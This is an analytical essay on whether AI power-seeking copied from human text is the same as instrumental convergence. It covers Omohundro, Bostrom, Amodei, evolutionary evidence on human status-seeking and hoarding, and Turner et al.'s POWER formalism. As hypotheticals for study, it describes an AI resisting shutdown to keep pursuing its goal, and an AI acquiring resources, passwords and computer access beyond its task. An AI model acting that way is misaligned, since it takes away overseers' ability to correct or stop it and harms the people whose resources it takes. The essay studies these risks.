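# Is Human Power-Seeking in Text a Compressed Form of Instrumental Convergence?

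## What are imitated and convergent power-seeking, and why might they be the same?

Power-seeking is acquiring or keeping resources, influence or freedom of action beyond what the present task requires. If a program asked to sort a folder of photographs also copies the administrator's password for later use, it has sought power on a very small scale. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence worry about the same pattern in far more capable systems and have two explanations for why it might appear. One is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system that is good at reaching goals will tend to seek it. The other is that the system learned from human writing, which is full of people who want power, and copied them.

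Whether these explanations are rivals depends partly on where the human desire for power came from, though writers on the subject usually treat them as rivals.

### Goals and means

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to get something else. Money is an instrumental goal for a couple saving for a house, but a final goal for a miser who just wants to have it. Agents include people, animals and some machines. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes artificial agents roughly as AI systems that have goals and beliefs about the outside world and act in whatever way they believe will best achieve those goals.

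The case for expecting machines to seek power goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's stock example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. The robot ranks possible futures by how much chess it gets to play in them (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). It can't play chess if someone has switched it off, so it ranks that future very low and acts to prevent it, although nobody gave it a fear of being switched off. The robot also has reason to seek resources, because space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work) help with almost every goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that money would buy the robot chess books and tutors, that more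 computing power would help to run its algorithms, and that it has a motive to rob banks and break into other people's computers, since its goal puts no negative weight on harming anyone.

The chess robot example gets much of its force from the goal of winning as many games as possible. That goal has no finishing point, so a little more of everything is always useful to the robot, whereas one can say how much the job with the folder of photographs needs and what would be more than enough.

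The standard wording of the instrumental convergence thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that attaining certain things would "increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many different situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses survival, keeping one's final goals unaltered, better thinking, better technology and more resources, but he does not list power by name. Tarsney points out that power plays little explicit role in either Omohundro's paper or Bostrom's. He treats it as a category that covers most of what they list, because an agent that survives has at least some power to pursue its goals, and resources, information and sharper thinking all give it more. Philosophers dispute whether power in general fits Bostrom's definition, and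 Tarsney concludes from his own formal analysis that the claim has "at least an element of truth".

Bostrom's thesis usually holds, but it has exceptions. An agent may find further resources not worth the effort if it lacks technology for gathering them easily, or if it has competitors about as strong as itself. Humans have mostly lived under both conditions. A modest goal does not guarantee that an agent will stop acquiring resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring them to recheck its count, as long as checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

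Bostrom also objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower can sometimes resist, whereas an agent can have an instrumental goal without feeling anything. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, since it avoids trouble that would interfere with most other plans, but we don't say that people have a drive to do it. The distinction matters because human ambition often does involve such a tug, while the convergence thesis requires only that the agent have a reason.

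In the same paper, Bostrom listed three grounds for predicting what a superintelligent machine would want. The first is what its designers intended. The second is that a machine made from a human template can be expected to inherit the human's motives, though he warned that the copying might corrupt them. The third is that some means are useful for almost any goal. His example of inheritance was whole brain emulation, a faithful digital copy of a person's brain, and a language model is not such a copy. Still, the paper already treats inherited and convergent motives as separate reasons to expect a machine to behave in a certain way.

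### How a language model could acquire either

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of mostly human text. Given a passage up to some point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training tries to minimise the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which is larger when the model gives the actual text a lower probability. To predict a novel well, the model has to predict what the characters will do next, including the greedy and ambitious ones. A character that a model has learned to simulate in this way, with traits and motives, is called a persona.

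Post-training is the later stage that turns this predictor into an assistant or an agent. Some of it is still imitation, as when developers show the model good answers to copy. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model instead attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the results, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. The score depends on whether the answer was correct or the task got done, regardless of what a human would have done. This training aims to maximize the expected reward, E[R], which has no term for matching human text.

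These two kinds of training match the two explanations. Imitated power-seeking occurs because a model learned to predict or copy people and characters who seek power. Convergent power-seeking arises through planning or training because power is useful for the agent's goals. Developers train the same model with pretraining and then with rewards for results, so both can happen in a single system.

### Amodei's two accounts

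*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, contrasts the two explanations. In what he calls the "usual argument", which he dates back at least 20 years, developers train a model in many environments to reach many goals, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. Some strategies help with all of these, and a key one is to gain as much power as possible in any environment. The model generalises this lesson into either an inherent tendency to seek power or a way of reasoning about each task that predictably leads it to seek power as a means. It then does the same in the real world because it treats the real world as another task.

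Amodei mentions these two outcomes together, but they are quite different. A model with the reasoning habit works out each time that power would help. In a model with the inherent tendency, power-seeking is a cached strategy, meaning a behaviour carried out from habit, instinct, custom or training without working out afresh whether it helps. Both count as convergent power-seeking because both develop when power is useful for the goals that training rewards.

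He objects that people mistake this loose argument about incentives for a proof. The argument tacitly assumes that a model pursues a single coherent goal and chooses its means purely by their consequences. He reports that Anthropic's researchers have found something more complicated. Models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining, and he relays the belief that post-training mostly selects one or more of the resulting personas, more than it gives the model a new goal. Post-training can also teach the model how to carry out its tasks, so the model need not derive its means from its ends. In a footnote, he mentions a hypothesis, of the kind known as the persona selection model, that the basic mechanisms behind Claude's behaviour first arose as ways to simulate characters.

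Amodei adds that power-seeking could itself be a persona. A model might have a power-hungry personality that it got from fiction or from pretraining more generally, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than what evil masterminds are trying to accomplish. Power would then be close to a final goal for the model, or just part of its character, and wouldn't need to serve any further plan.

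This is an essay, not an experiment, and it hedges its claim about what post-training does ("is believed to"). It does show that someone who has watched these systems being built for over a decade takes the imitated route seriously as an alternative to the convergent one. He writes that the persona might emerge "rather than" power-seeking that comes from reasoning about consequences. He does not explain why there are so many power-hungry people and characters for a model to learn from.

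### The common-origin claim

Suppose the answer is that human beings seek power because, for their ancestors or for the people around them, it worked. Then a model that copies an ambitious human is copying the product of an earlier search for what works. This is the common-origin claim. It has no canonical statement, and its parts come from different places, but one can set it out as three premises and a conclusion:

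1. Human power-seeking, in forms such as ambition, status-seeking and hoarding, spread because it was useful.
2. Human text records it, in histories, novels, business advice, court files and ordinary conversation.
3. Language models learn it from that text during pretraining.
4. So what they copy is already a convergent strategy, which evolution and culture found first and which the model receives ready-made.

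GreaterWrong's wiki article *Instrumental convergence* comes closest to a published version of the opening premise. According to the article, natural selection gave humans many independent drives that can be seen as special variants of convergent strategies. Its example is curiosity. A machine that cared only about paperclips would calculate how much each new fact would help it make paperclips, then learn the useful ones. People do something similar without the calculation, because they enjoy finding things out. The common-origin claim extends this idea from curiosity to power.

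Omohundro argued in his talk that competing species have an incentive to exploit each other's irrational behaviour. Natural selection then tends to remove that behaviour, so evolution pushes animals towards acting as rational agents would. But he said evolution can only correct weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting, whereas a machine that examines its own design could look for all of them.

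Bostrom's remarks on human wealth fit the claim less well. People usually gather far more than their biological needs require, and he attributes much of this to social concerns about status, mates, friends and influence. He calls it entirely unwarranted to infer that a machine with no social rivals would stop at some modest level, because it could use more resources to run faster and for longer, keep backups and build defences. So in his account, a person and a machine can both accumulate without limit, but for different immediate reasons.

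The argument depends on two ambiguous words. "Useful" in the opening premise might mean useful for leaving descendants or for getting whatever a particular person wants, but the conclusion needs something like Bostrom's sense, useful for a wide range of final goals. "Learn" might mean that a model comes to know how people seek power, as a historian does, or that it becomes disposed to seek power as they do. Only a model with that disposition shows imitated power-seeking.

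People also have restraints, which are dispositions that limit power-seeking. Examples are reciprocity (returning favours and keeping bargains), satiation (wanting less of a thing after getting some), obedience to norms, and satisficing (stopping at an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best). A companion claim is that restraints, like power-seeking, spread because they were useful, and that models learn both from the text that records them. Restraints can be useful even within the theory of instrumental convergence. Bostrom observes that an agent whom nobody trusts to keep a bargain will miss out on good deals, and so may have reason to adopt promise-keeping as a final goal. Omohundro likened his chess robot to a "paranoid human sociopath" and cited an estimate that sociopaths make up 4% of the population, but a model that learns from human text also learns from the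 other 96%.

### Four ways for the distinction to collapse

Someone who accepts the common-origin claim may say that imitated and convergent power-seeking are the same. That could mean at least four things, which an everyday example helps to distinguish. Two neighbours lock their front doors every night. One has read the burglary figures and decided that locking the door is worth the trouble. The other does it because her parents always did, and they started after a burglary on their street.

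Burglary explains both neighbours' behaviour, so the behaviour has a shared origin. The corresponding historical claim about AI is that the usefulness of power explains both why a system trained on results would arrive at power-seeking and why the humans whom models copy were already seeking power. The numbered argument concludes with a claim of this sort.

They also behave alike, at least on an ordinary night, and someone watching from the street couldn't tell which of them had done the calculation. For AI, this would mean that a model with a power-hungry persona and a model that pursues power as a means do the same things. For example, both would keep passwords they no longer need. This could be true in familiar situations but not in unusual ones.

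One neighbour weighs costs against benefits, and the other follows a custom. The models would have no such difference if imitated and convergent power-seeking ran on the same inner process. This could be the case if a model can't convincingly play a schemer without doing some actual scheming. It could also be the case if the reward-trained model isn't calculating either, and both models are running a cached strategy.

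In the last, practical sense, the distinction collapses if whatever cures one kind of power-seeking also cures the other. If burglaries stopped, new figures would change the first neighbour's mind but might not change the second's habit. The remedies proposed for AI also seem to address different problems. Omohundro wanted designers to build cooperative goals into autonomous systems and to surround them with laws and enforcement, which suits an agent that weighs what it stands to gain. Amodei puts much of his hope in a written constitution, a document of values and principles that Anthropic uses in training to teach Claude what a good AI is like, and he compares this to a child taking on the virtues of fictional role models. The neighbours share an origin and a behaviour but still need different remedies, so an argument for collapse in one sense does not settle the others.

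## Did human power-seeking evolve as a means to other ends?

The common-origin claim assumes that human power-seeking spread because it was useful. A much older argument for the usefulness of power doesn't depend on that history. In "Of the Difference of Manners", chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes attributed to every human being "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death.

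Hobbes thought greed was only part of the reason people seek power. Some would be content with moderate power, but they can't be sure of keeping what they have unless they acquire more. A farmer with enough grain for the winter still has a use for a wall to protect it, then for friends to help him defend it, and then for a say in who becomes magistrate. Even kings, who have the most power, work to secure it through laws at home and wars abroad. Hobbes also thought that people differ in their passions and in their ideas about how to get what they want. His view is close to Bostrom's thesis, applied to people instead of machines, because people with different ends all seek power as a means.

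Hobbes also writes that once a king has made his position safe, he starts to want something new, perhaps fame, ease or flattery about some talent. This fits less well with the idea that people seek power because they are insecure. The farmer no longer has a reason to seek power once his wall is high enough. Insecurity doesn't explain why many ambitious people keep seeking power well past that point.

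### What selection favours and what people want

A squirrel raised indoors that has never lived through a winter will still try to bury nuts in a bare floor. Biologists explain this at two levels. The ultimate explanation is that squirrels which stored food survived the winter and left more young. The proximate explanation is whatever happens inside this squirrel, such as an urge to dig when it has a nut and isn't hungry. The squirrel has no plan for the winter, and its burying is in effect a cached strategy. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, pointed out that organisms in general carry out the adaptations selection has given them, rather than calculating how to maximise their fitness (roughly, their genetic contribution to later generations).

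The evolutionary history of ambition can likewise differ from an ambitious person's motives. A woman may run for mayor to mend the roads, which makes office an instrumental goal, or simply because she likes the idea of being mayor. We can't tell from either motive whether ambition helped her ancestors raise children. People could also want power as a means without having an evolved drive for it. Someone clever enough to notice that money is useful will try to get some, just as they would learn to use any other tool.

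Natural selection could have spread power-seeking only if people differed in how much they sought power and those differences were partly heritable. Seeking more power also had to lead to having more of it, and having more had to lead to more surviving descendants. Anthropologists have mostly measured the relationship between having power or status and having children.

### Status

von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men’s status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, define status as relative access to contested resources within a group, particularly the deference or admiration of its members. People can get it in two ways. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, distinguish dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it, from prestige, which is deference that others give freely.

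Their theory of prestige starts from how much humans learn from each other. Selection favoured learners who could tell which people were most successful and copy them. Copying works better up close, so learners came to flatter and defer to the people they wanted to copy, in exchange for their company. Once many people did this, a newcomer could see who received the most deference and start by copying that person. The theory better explains why people give deference than why they crave it, although a craving would make sense if deference brought help and mates.

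Some evidence counts against the part about lessons. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* reports both kinds of hierarchy in real groups, but no relation between a person's place in them and knowledge of the task at hand. This suggests that prestige is a poor guide to who knows most, at least in those groups. The distinction between the two routes has better support. According to *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, researchers have documented both as effective ways to gain rank in North America and in small-scale societies elsewhere.

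Von Rueden and Jaeggi combined 288 statistical associations from 46 studies to find out whether status led to more children. The studies measured a man's status by his physical formidability (such as height, strength or record as a warrior), hunting skill, wealth or political influence. They measured his reproductive success by outcomes such as wives, births and surviving children. The overall correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.31.

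| Group | Number of associations | Effect of male status | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 64 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.32 |
| Horticulturalists | 108 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Agriculturalists | 101 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.34 |
| Pastoralists | 15 | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| Other primates (mating success only) | 53 | 0.80 | 0.43 to 1.19 |

These figures use Fisher's z, a scale that stretches large correlations and barely changes small ones. On the ordinary scale, the human figure is still about 0.19, and the figure for other primates is about 0.66. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line relation accounts for under 4% of the variation for men and about 44% for other male primates. The primate figure covers only mating success, but the gap remains when the human figure is also limited to mating success. That human effect was about 0.20 in societies where men could have several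 wives and 0.13 in monogamous ones.

The result for foragers matters most for the common-origin claim. Humans lived by foraging for most of their history, and many known foragers are fairly egalitarian. If status had helped men to reproduce only after farming produced chiefs and large estates, selection would have had only about 10,000 years to favor seeking it. von Rueden and Jaeggi found no significant difference between foragers and other societies in how strongly men's status was linked to reproduction. Modern foragers may not resemble ancient ones, so status could have mattered more or less in the past than it does among foragers today. It may have mattered more if modern foragers are more egalitarian because they have been left with poor land.

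A correlation of 0.19 could be strong enough to have shaped human motives. The standard formula for a trait's response to selection can be written as R = h² × r × c. Here R is the change per generation in standard deviations of the trait, h² is the share of variation due to inherited differences, r is the trait's correlation with the number of surviving children, and c is the standard deviation of that number divided by its mean. Suppose, for illustration, that h² is 0.3 and c is 0.5. With r at 0.19, R is about 0.03, so the trait would shift by one standard deviation in about 35 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

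However, 0.19 is the correlation for having status, and the premise is about seeking it. If wanting status correlates at 0.3 with getting it, and affects the number of children in no other way, r falls to about 0.06 and the same shift takes about 117 generations. Seeking status can also lead to injuries and make enemies, which could cancel the gain. So the small correlation doesn't refute the premise, but it doesn't establish it either, because none of the four kinds of status measure records how much a man wanted status.

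This leaves open the possibility that status and reproduction go together without selection having favoured a desire for status. A tall, healthy man may win fights, bring home more meat and father more children without caring much about his standing. A man's status may also result partly from marrying and having children, since his children and in-laws can become allies who raise it.

The benefit also varies widely between similar societies. Among two horticultural peoples of the Amazon, Yanomamö warriors had more surviving children than other men, but Waorani warriors did not. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* notes that the link between hunting reputation and reproductive success is less clear among very egalitarian foragers, such as the Hadza of Tanzania and the Batek of Malaysia. Hadza men with better reputations did have younger wives, but among the Batek,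 neither foraging returns nor willingness to share predicted lifetime reproductive success well.

Most of this evidence is about men. Smith (2016), in *Status effects on men's reproductive success*, a commentary on the meta-analysis, calls attempts to gain or keep status ubiquitous in human groups and particularly evident among men. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, on a people of Amazonian Bolivia, describes women's competition for status as less overt but equally important. Status consistently raises fitness in most female mammals, but Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022), in *Dominance in humans*, report that the effect in women is more variable and less studied. In modern industrial societies, they find that status has little or no benefit for men's reproduction and often a negative effect on women's. A drive can outlast the conditions that favoured it, as the indoor squirrel shows,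 so these modern findings don't refute an evolutionary origin, but reproductive data from today's societies can't confirm one either.

### Do people want status for its own sake?

A 2015 review of psychological research by Anderson, Hildreth and Howland concluded that the desire for status is a fundamental human motive. People in many cultures work to gain and protect status, and their well-being and health appear to depend on it. The link to health seems to depend partly on the society. High-status Tsimane men have lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and less respiratory illness. Among the Hadza, who actively discourage status-seeking, status did not predict stress in men, and *Status does not predict stress* found the same for women.

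*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that evolution succeeded in making humans pursue status. People who worry about AI often say that evolution failed to give humans its own "goal", since people use contraception and few try to maximise their number of descendants. What counts as high status differs hugely between cultures, yet people learn to recognise it and spend decades building careers to get it, in occupations that no ancestor had. The post contrasts this with male sexual desire, which responds to outward signs of fertility and doesn't fade when a man learns that a particular woman is infertile. Status-seekers seem to follow the status itself when its outward signs change.

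If this is right, many people pursue status as a final goal and use long-range planning to reach it, even though evolution may have favoured the desire for status as a means to reproduction. The author suggests that either wanting status improved our ancestors' fitness more than an intuitive grasp of fitness would have, or a concept of status was easier to build into a brain.

The post drew a lot of criticism, and its author later called it badly written and restated a narrower claim. The new claim was that evolution can make an abstract concept into a long-term target, and that status appears to be an example. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, proposed a more modest mechanism that he calls "Approval Reward". In his account, a person finds it rewarding when someone else, especially a friend or idol, feels good while thinking about or dealing with them. The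 response begins with face-to-face encounters and spreads to similar situations, such as online discussions. On this account, a boy can want to sit with the popular children at lunch and dream of becoming a film star without having any concept that connects the two wishes.

Another commenter separated four things that the post had treated as one. Status-seekers do use their understanding of the world and plan over years. It is much less clear that all their status-related wishes serve a single purpose, or that this purpose matches any target an observer could specify in advance. People may be calling "status" whatever humans turn out to pursue. A third commenter, who accepted much of the argument, added that people mostly want enough status rather than the maximum.

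The common-origin claim doesn't depend much on whether the brain contains a desire for status or a desire for approval. In either case, the person wants something social for its own sake and may plan for years to get it. It would matter more if, as the discussion also suggests, status is a resource that people with almost any wishes learn to value. Status would then be an instrumental goal, and evolution would only have to provide the wishes and some skill at finding strategies. If status were only instrumental, people would have little reason to want it where it brought them nothing else. Yet many people care a good deal about their standing on forums where nobody sees their face, or in obscure hobbies and video games, which suggests that the desire doesn't depend entirely on what else status can bring. These arguments all rest on everyday observation, and the post reports no experiment.

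### Ambition

Ambition is the wish to reach a position where one can make decisions for oneself or for others. One part of it, the readiness to coerce others, seems evolutionarily old. Zeng and colleagues point out that dominance hierarchies shape the social lives of chimpanzees and bonobos, our closest living relatives. Babies of 6 to 10 months use size and strength to predict who will give way and who will get the prize. Hierarchies form among children as young as 2, and physical aggression peaks at about age 2 or 3 in both sexes and across cultures, then declines as children take on local norms. Such an early and widespread pattern would be surprising if children learned dominance only from their culture.

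But selection for dominance isn't the same as selection for as much of it as possible, as a standard model called the hawk-dove game shows. Two animals meet over a resource worth V. A hawk always fights for all of it, while a dove shares with another dove and gives way to a hawk. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning V or paying C, the cost of losing. If p is the proportion of hawks in the population, the average payoffs are:

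- Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V
- Dove: (1 − p)V/2

When C is greater than V, hawks and doves do equally well at p = V/C. With V = 4 and C = 10, the population settles at 40% hawks. If hawks become more common than that, they meet each other too often and doves do better. Animals that can switch roles do better still by fighting in some situations and yielding in others, for example by giving way to whoever arrived first. Selection under such conditions would produce people who are good at judging when to push and when to back down, and it could leave lasting differences between them.

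More elaborate models add further conditions. *Transmission of social status drives cooperation and offspring philopatry* models how rank passes from one generation to the next. In the model, low-ranking individuals evolve to harm others to gain rank only if high rank brings valuable resources, the harm is effective, and those who inflict it benefit themselves. These conditions conflict because inheritance makes high rank more valuable but also harder to take. In the model, they all hold only in a limited range of circumstances, and lower inequality can strengthen selection for status-seeking.

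Zeng and colleagues describe a study of more than 350 business students who worked in teams of five or six for a month. Students whose teammates rated them as dominant at the start had more influence at the end, even after controlling for their initial influence. In their own reanalysis of data on non-industrial societies, the effect on the number of surviving children was 0.18 for physical formidability, their proxy for dominance, and 0.30 for hunting ability, their proxy for prestige. Both estimates have wide intervals, and strength is a crude measure of readiness to intimidate. The evidence that seeking power leads to getting it thus comes largely from modern organisations, while the evidence that having power leads to more descendants comes from small-scale societies. Combining them assumes that ambition worked in foraging bands much as it does in a business school. Coercion was probably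 riskier in those bands, since others could unite against a bully, and Cheng argues that humans evolved to resist coercive dominance while tolerating prestige.

Psychologists have also studied what people hope to get from power, which can mean influence over others or autonomy, the freedom from others' influence. Lammers and colleagues separated the two in nine studies published in 2016, with participants in Europe, the United States and India. People's desire for power depended on how far they experienced it as autonomy, not on how far they experienced it as influence. Gaining autonomy reduced their desire for power, but gaining influence did not, which suggests that they wanted power as a means to autonomy.

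These studies suggest that people often want influence as a means to independence, which is close to what Hobbes believed. *Power and Choice* similarly proposes that power over others and freedom to choose both serve a sense of personal control, and predicts that people who lack one will want more of the other. In economics experiments, people also often prefer to keep the right to decide even when it doesn't earn them more.

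But autonomy is a kind of power, if power includes freedom of action. The results don't show whether people want independence for its own sake or for what it lets them do. Influence may also be a poor way to gain autonomy. *Does influence beget autonomy?* (Leach, Weick and Lammers, 2017) combined new data from 298 people with existing data from 498. People who lacked autonomy also tended to lack influence, but those with a lot of influence did not have especially high autonomy. A promoted manager, for example, may have more people to direct but also more to answer to. If she sought the promotion to gain independence, she may then seek another for the same reason. That would produce Hobbes's restless desire without any final goal of commanding others, but neither set of studies followed people through their careers to see whether this happens.

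The evidence on autonomy comes from people's present motives and can't show how those motives evolved. A lasting career ambition also needs institutions that offer careers. A forager can hope to be the best hunter in camp but has no organization to rise through. Zeng and colleagues note that meritocratic institutions and enforceable property rights allow admired people to turn prestige into wealth and formal authority, and so into control over others. They also think these institutions have made prestige more important over the last few centuries.

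Culture can select for ambition without genetic change. If young people copy those who succeed, they may copy their drive along with their skills, and the drive will spread even if successful people have fewer children. Institutions that reward ambition may also outcompete others. An army that promotes officers for winning battles will tend to fill up with ambitious officers, and if it conquers its neighbours, its customs may spread. In these cases ambition still spreads because it is useful, but it may serve the army's ends rather than the officer's. Competition between groups can also favour customs that restrict powerful people. Some anthropologists think monogamy spread among agricultural societies because it reduced competition between men and made groups more productive. Von Rueden and Jaeggi caution that cultural evolution alone does not easily explain why high-status men would give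 up chances to reproduce.

### Hoarding

Of the three behaviours, the evolutionary evidence is weakest for hoarding, which means keeping more than one needs now. Hoarding still seems the simplest to explain, since anyone who might face a bad harvest has reason to store food.

The meta-analysis of men's reproduction includes material wealth, measured by livestock, land, income or the total value of a man's possessions. Wealth had almost the same effect as hunting skill or political influence. This is evidence that wealth helped men to reproduce, but it doesn't show whether hoarding did, because it compares richer men with poorer ones and doesn't separate those who save from those who spend. A man may have a large herd because he inherited it, because he is a skilled herder or because he hoards animals, and the data don't distinguish these reasons.

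In many societies people get much of the benefit of wealth by giving it away. Prestige often rests on generosity, and allies help in illness, conflict or famine. A hunter with more meat than his family can eat before it spoils may do better to feed others who can feed him later. The best protection against a bad year would then have been a good reputation and allies, and selection for building those is quite different from selection for storing up goods.

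The benefit of accumulating goods also depends on whether one can pass them on. In 2009, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues compared material wealth with relational wealth (such as social ties) and embodied wealth (such as strength and skill) in 21 small-scale populations. Parents passed on much more of their advantage in herding and farming societies than among foragers and horticulturalists, and inequality followed the same pattern. Unlike good aim, herds and fields can outlast their owner. At the equal extreme, *Status does not predict stress* reports no differences in personal property or wealth among Hadza women.

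Not all foragers live like this. Some on the west coast of North America settled in dense communities, recognised chiefs and took private control of river fisheries. In western North America, private control of such sites went along with men having several wives. Accumulating wealth can therefore bring reproductive benefits without farming, if there is a resource that an owner can defend. Where accumulation is common, wealth can even reduce fertility, because parents whose children depend on a large inheritance may have fewer of them, for example to avoid dividing the family's land. This is one reason von Rueden and Jaeggi offer for why status had no stronger effect on reproduction in farming societies than among foragers.

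This pattern fits the explanation that people notice what they can store, defend and bequeath, and that customs develop around it. It gives less support to a general evolved urge to accumulate. People may still have such an urge, perhaps from an old response to scarcity, but a correlation between wealth and children can't reveal it. Hobbes's argument explains accumulating wealth better than it explains seeking status, because insecurity gives almost anyone a reason to store things. A miser who keeps saving when he is safe and has no heirs needs another explanation, such as habit, fear or pleasure in the money itself.

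### How well the premise holds

The evidence that power-seeking evolved as a means to other ends is strongest for status-seeking. In many kinds of non-industrial society, men with higher status had more surviving children, and people almost everywhere care about status. Evidence is missing about women, and about the desire for status itself as distinct from the traits that bring it. Some form of status-seeking probably evolved as a means to reproduction, but people now seem to want status, or the approval that goes with it, largely for its own sake.

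There is a good case that people's readiness to compete for dominance when the odds are favourable evolved as a means to other ends, but the case is much weaker for an unlimited appetite for command. The experiments on autonomy suggest that many people seek authority over others mainly to avoid being under someone else's. The long-term, planned ambitions of politicians and executives depend so much on institutions that genetic selection can only partly explain them. Cultural selection could explain more, if usefulness to an organisation counts.

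Hoarding is clearly useful wherever goods last and their owner can protect them, and that is enough to explain why sensible people would hoard and successful customs would encourage it. Whether hoarding also spread by natural selection as a drive in its own right is still an open question. Researchers could begin to answer it by measuring how people with the same wealth differ in what they save, share and spend, and how their children fare.

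## Does an evolved human drive count as instrumental convergence?

If researchers showed that ambition, status-seeking and hoarding all spread because they helped people leave descendants, that would confirm the opening premise of the common-origin claim, but it would not make these drives examples of instrumental convergence. A peacock's tail also spread because it helped peacocks reproduce, and nobody expects one to be useful to a machine with an arbitrary goal.

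The convergence thesis is about agents whose final goals differ widely. Natural selection isn't an agent, and even if we loosely treat it as one, it has only one goal. A trait spreads when the animals that carry it leave more descendants, whatever else it does for them. If selection favoured a drive for status, status was a good means of leaving more descendants. But status may still be useless to an agent that wants to prove theorems or count grains of sand.

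This is easy to miss because biologists also use the word "convergence." Convergent evolution happens when separate lineages arrive at a similar feature, as birds and bats did with flight. The lineages differ, but reproductive success determines which features spread in all of them.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the claim about many goals a mathematical form. They model the world as a set of states and an agent that moves between them one step at a time. A goal is a reward function, R, which assigns a number to every state. A state's power is roughly how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals:

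POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent is in.
- γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. A reward that lies t steps in the future counts for γ to the power t of its full value.
- V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from s onwards if it acted in the best possible way for the goal R.
- R(s) is the reward for the state the agent is already in. The formula subtracts it because the agent has no control over where it starts.
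- E is the average over goals drawn from some probability distribution D. The choice of D matters a great deal.
- (1 − γ)/γ rescales the total to something like a reward per step, so that the figure doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

An agent stands at a fork in a path. The left path leads to a hall with one door, which opens onto a garden. The right path leads to a hall with three doors that lead to a library, a workshop and a kitchen. Once the agent goes through a door, it stays there for good.

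We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw the value of each of the four places independently from the same continuous distribution. Each place is then equally likely to be the best. Three of the four are to the right, so the best place is there with probability 3/4. An agent that picks the best place will usually go right, even though we gave it no preference for going right.

From either hall, the agent walks to the best place it can reach and stays, so V* is R(s) plus γ/(1 − γ) times the value of that place. POWER is therefore the average value of the best reachable place. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of n draws averages n/(n + 1), so POWER is 1/2 for the left hall and 3/4 for the right. Another distribution would change these figures, but the probability that the best place lies to the right would still be 3/4.

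Suppose we know that the agent wants only to be in the garden. It goes left every time, and the three doors on the right make no difference. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on D. If D puts all its weight on a goal that rewards only being shut down, then shutdown has the most POWER of any state. Their theorem avoids the problem by swapping rewards between states, and "most" in the theorem means most of the swapped versions. Starting from "garden 1, everywhere else 0", swaps can move the 1 to any of the four places, and three of the four resulting goals favour going right.

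Natural selection resembles the agent with the known goal. If the garden is where animals leave descendants, selection favours animals that go left, even though agents with other goals would go right. An evolved drive might also suit those other goals, but we would have to show that separately.

### Can many goals be found in human evolution?

The best reply to this objection is that reproduction depended on different things at different times. In a drought it might depend on knowing a distant waterhole, and in a feud on having cousins who could fight. Suppose an animal has to choose a path before it learns which place will matter that year. If the values vary from year to year as in the uniform example, the right path gives it an average value of 3/4 and the left path 1/2. The animal's ignorance about the coming year then has the same effect as our ignorance about an agent's goal. Selection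 could favour strength, stores or allies for much the same mathematical reason that many goals favour POWER.

This reply depends on conditions changing enough that different things become valuable. Our ancestors needed water and safety from predators nearly every year, and probably never needed titanium. Extra options also have to be easy and safe to get, since the effort or danger of getting them can outweigh their value. So the reply makes a reasonable case for some general-purpose drives, such as a liking for freedom of action, but not for traits like the peacock's tail, which served one narrow purpose.

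People today also want many different things, and power helps with a lot of them, as Hobbes saw. This is convergence across goals, but it gives people a reason to seek power now whether or not they evolved a craving for it. The range of goals is also narrower than it looks. Most human projects need other people's cooperation, so a good reputation helps with many of them. A machine making paperclips alone on a distant moon would still need energy, but a reputation would be no use to it.

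Status is therefore a weaker candidate for a convergent means than resources or freedom of action. It is also relative, since one person can rise in rank only if someone else falls. Power in the mathematical sense need not be relative. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend has complete power over the order, but none outranks the others, so a person who craved status would still have something to compete for.

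On the other hand, developers train AI systems on tasks that people want done, such as booking travel or running a business, not on goals drawn from all possible goals. Many of these tasks involve persuading or working with other people. For such systems, a means that helps with most human projects may matter more than one that would help most possible minds.

Similar behaviour in other species supports the part of Bostrom's thesis about a wide range of situations, but not the part about a wide range of goals. Trees in a forest grow tall to take light from one another, although a forest of short trees would get the same light and need less wood for their trunks. Grabbing resources therefore doesn't require a social instinct or even a brain. But every tree's height evolved because it helped trees to reproduce, so adding more species only adds situations in which the same criterion applies.

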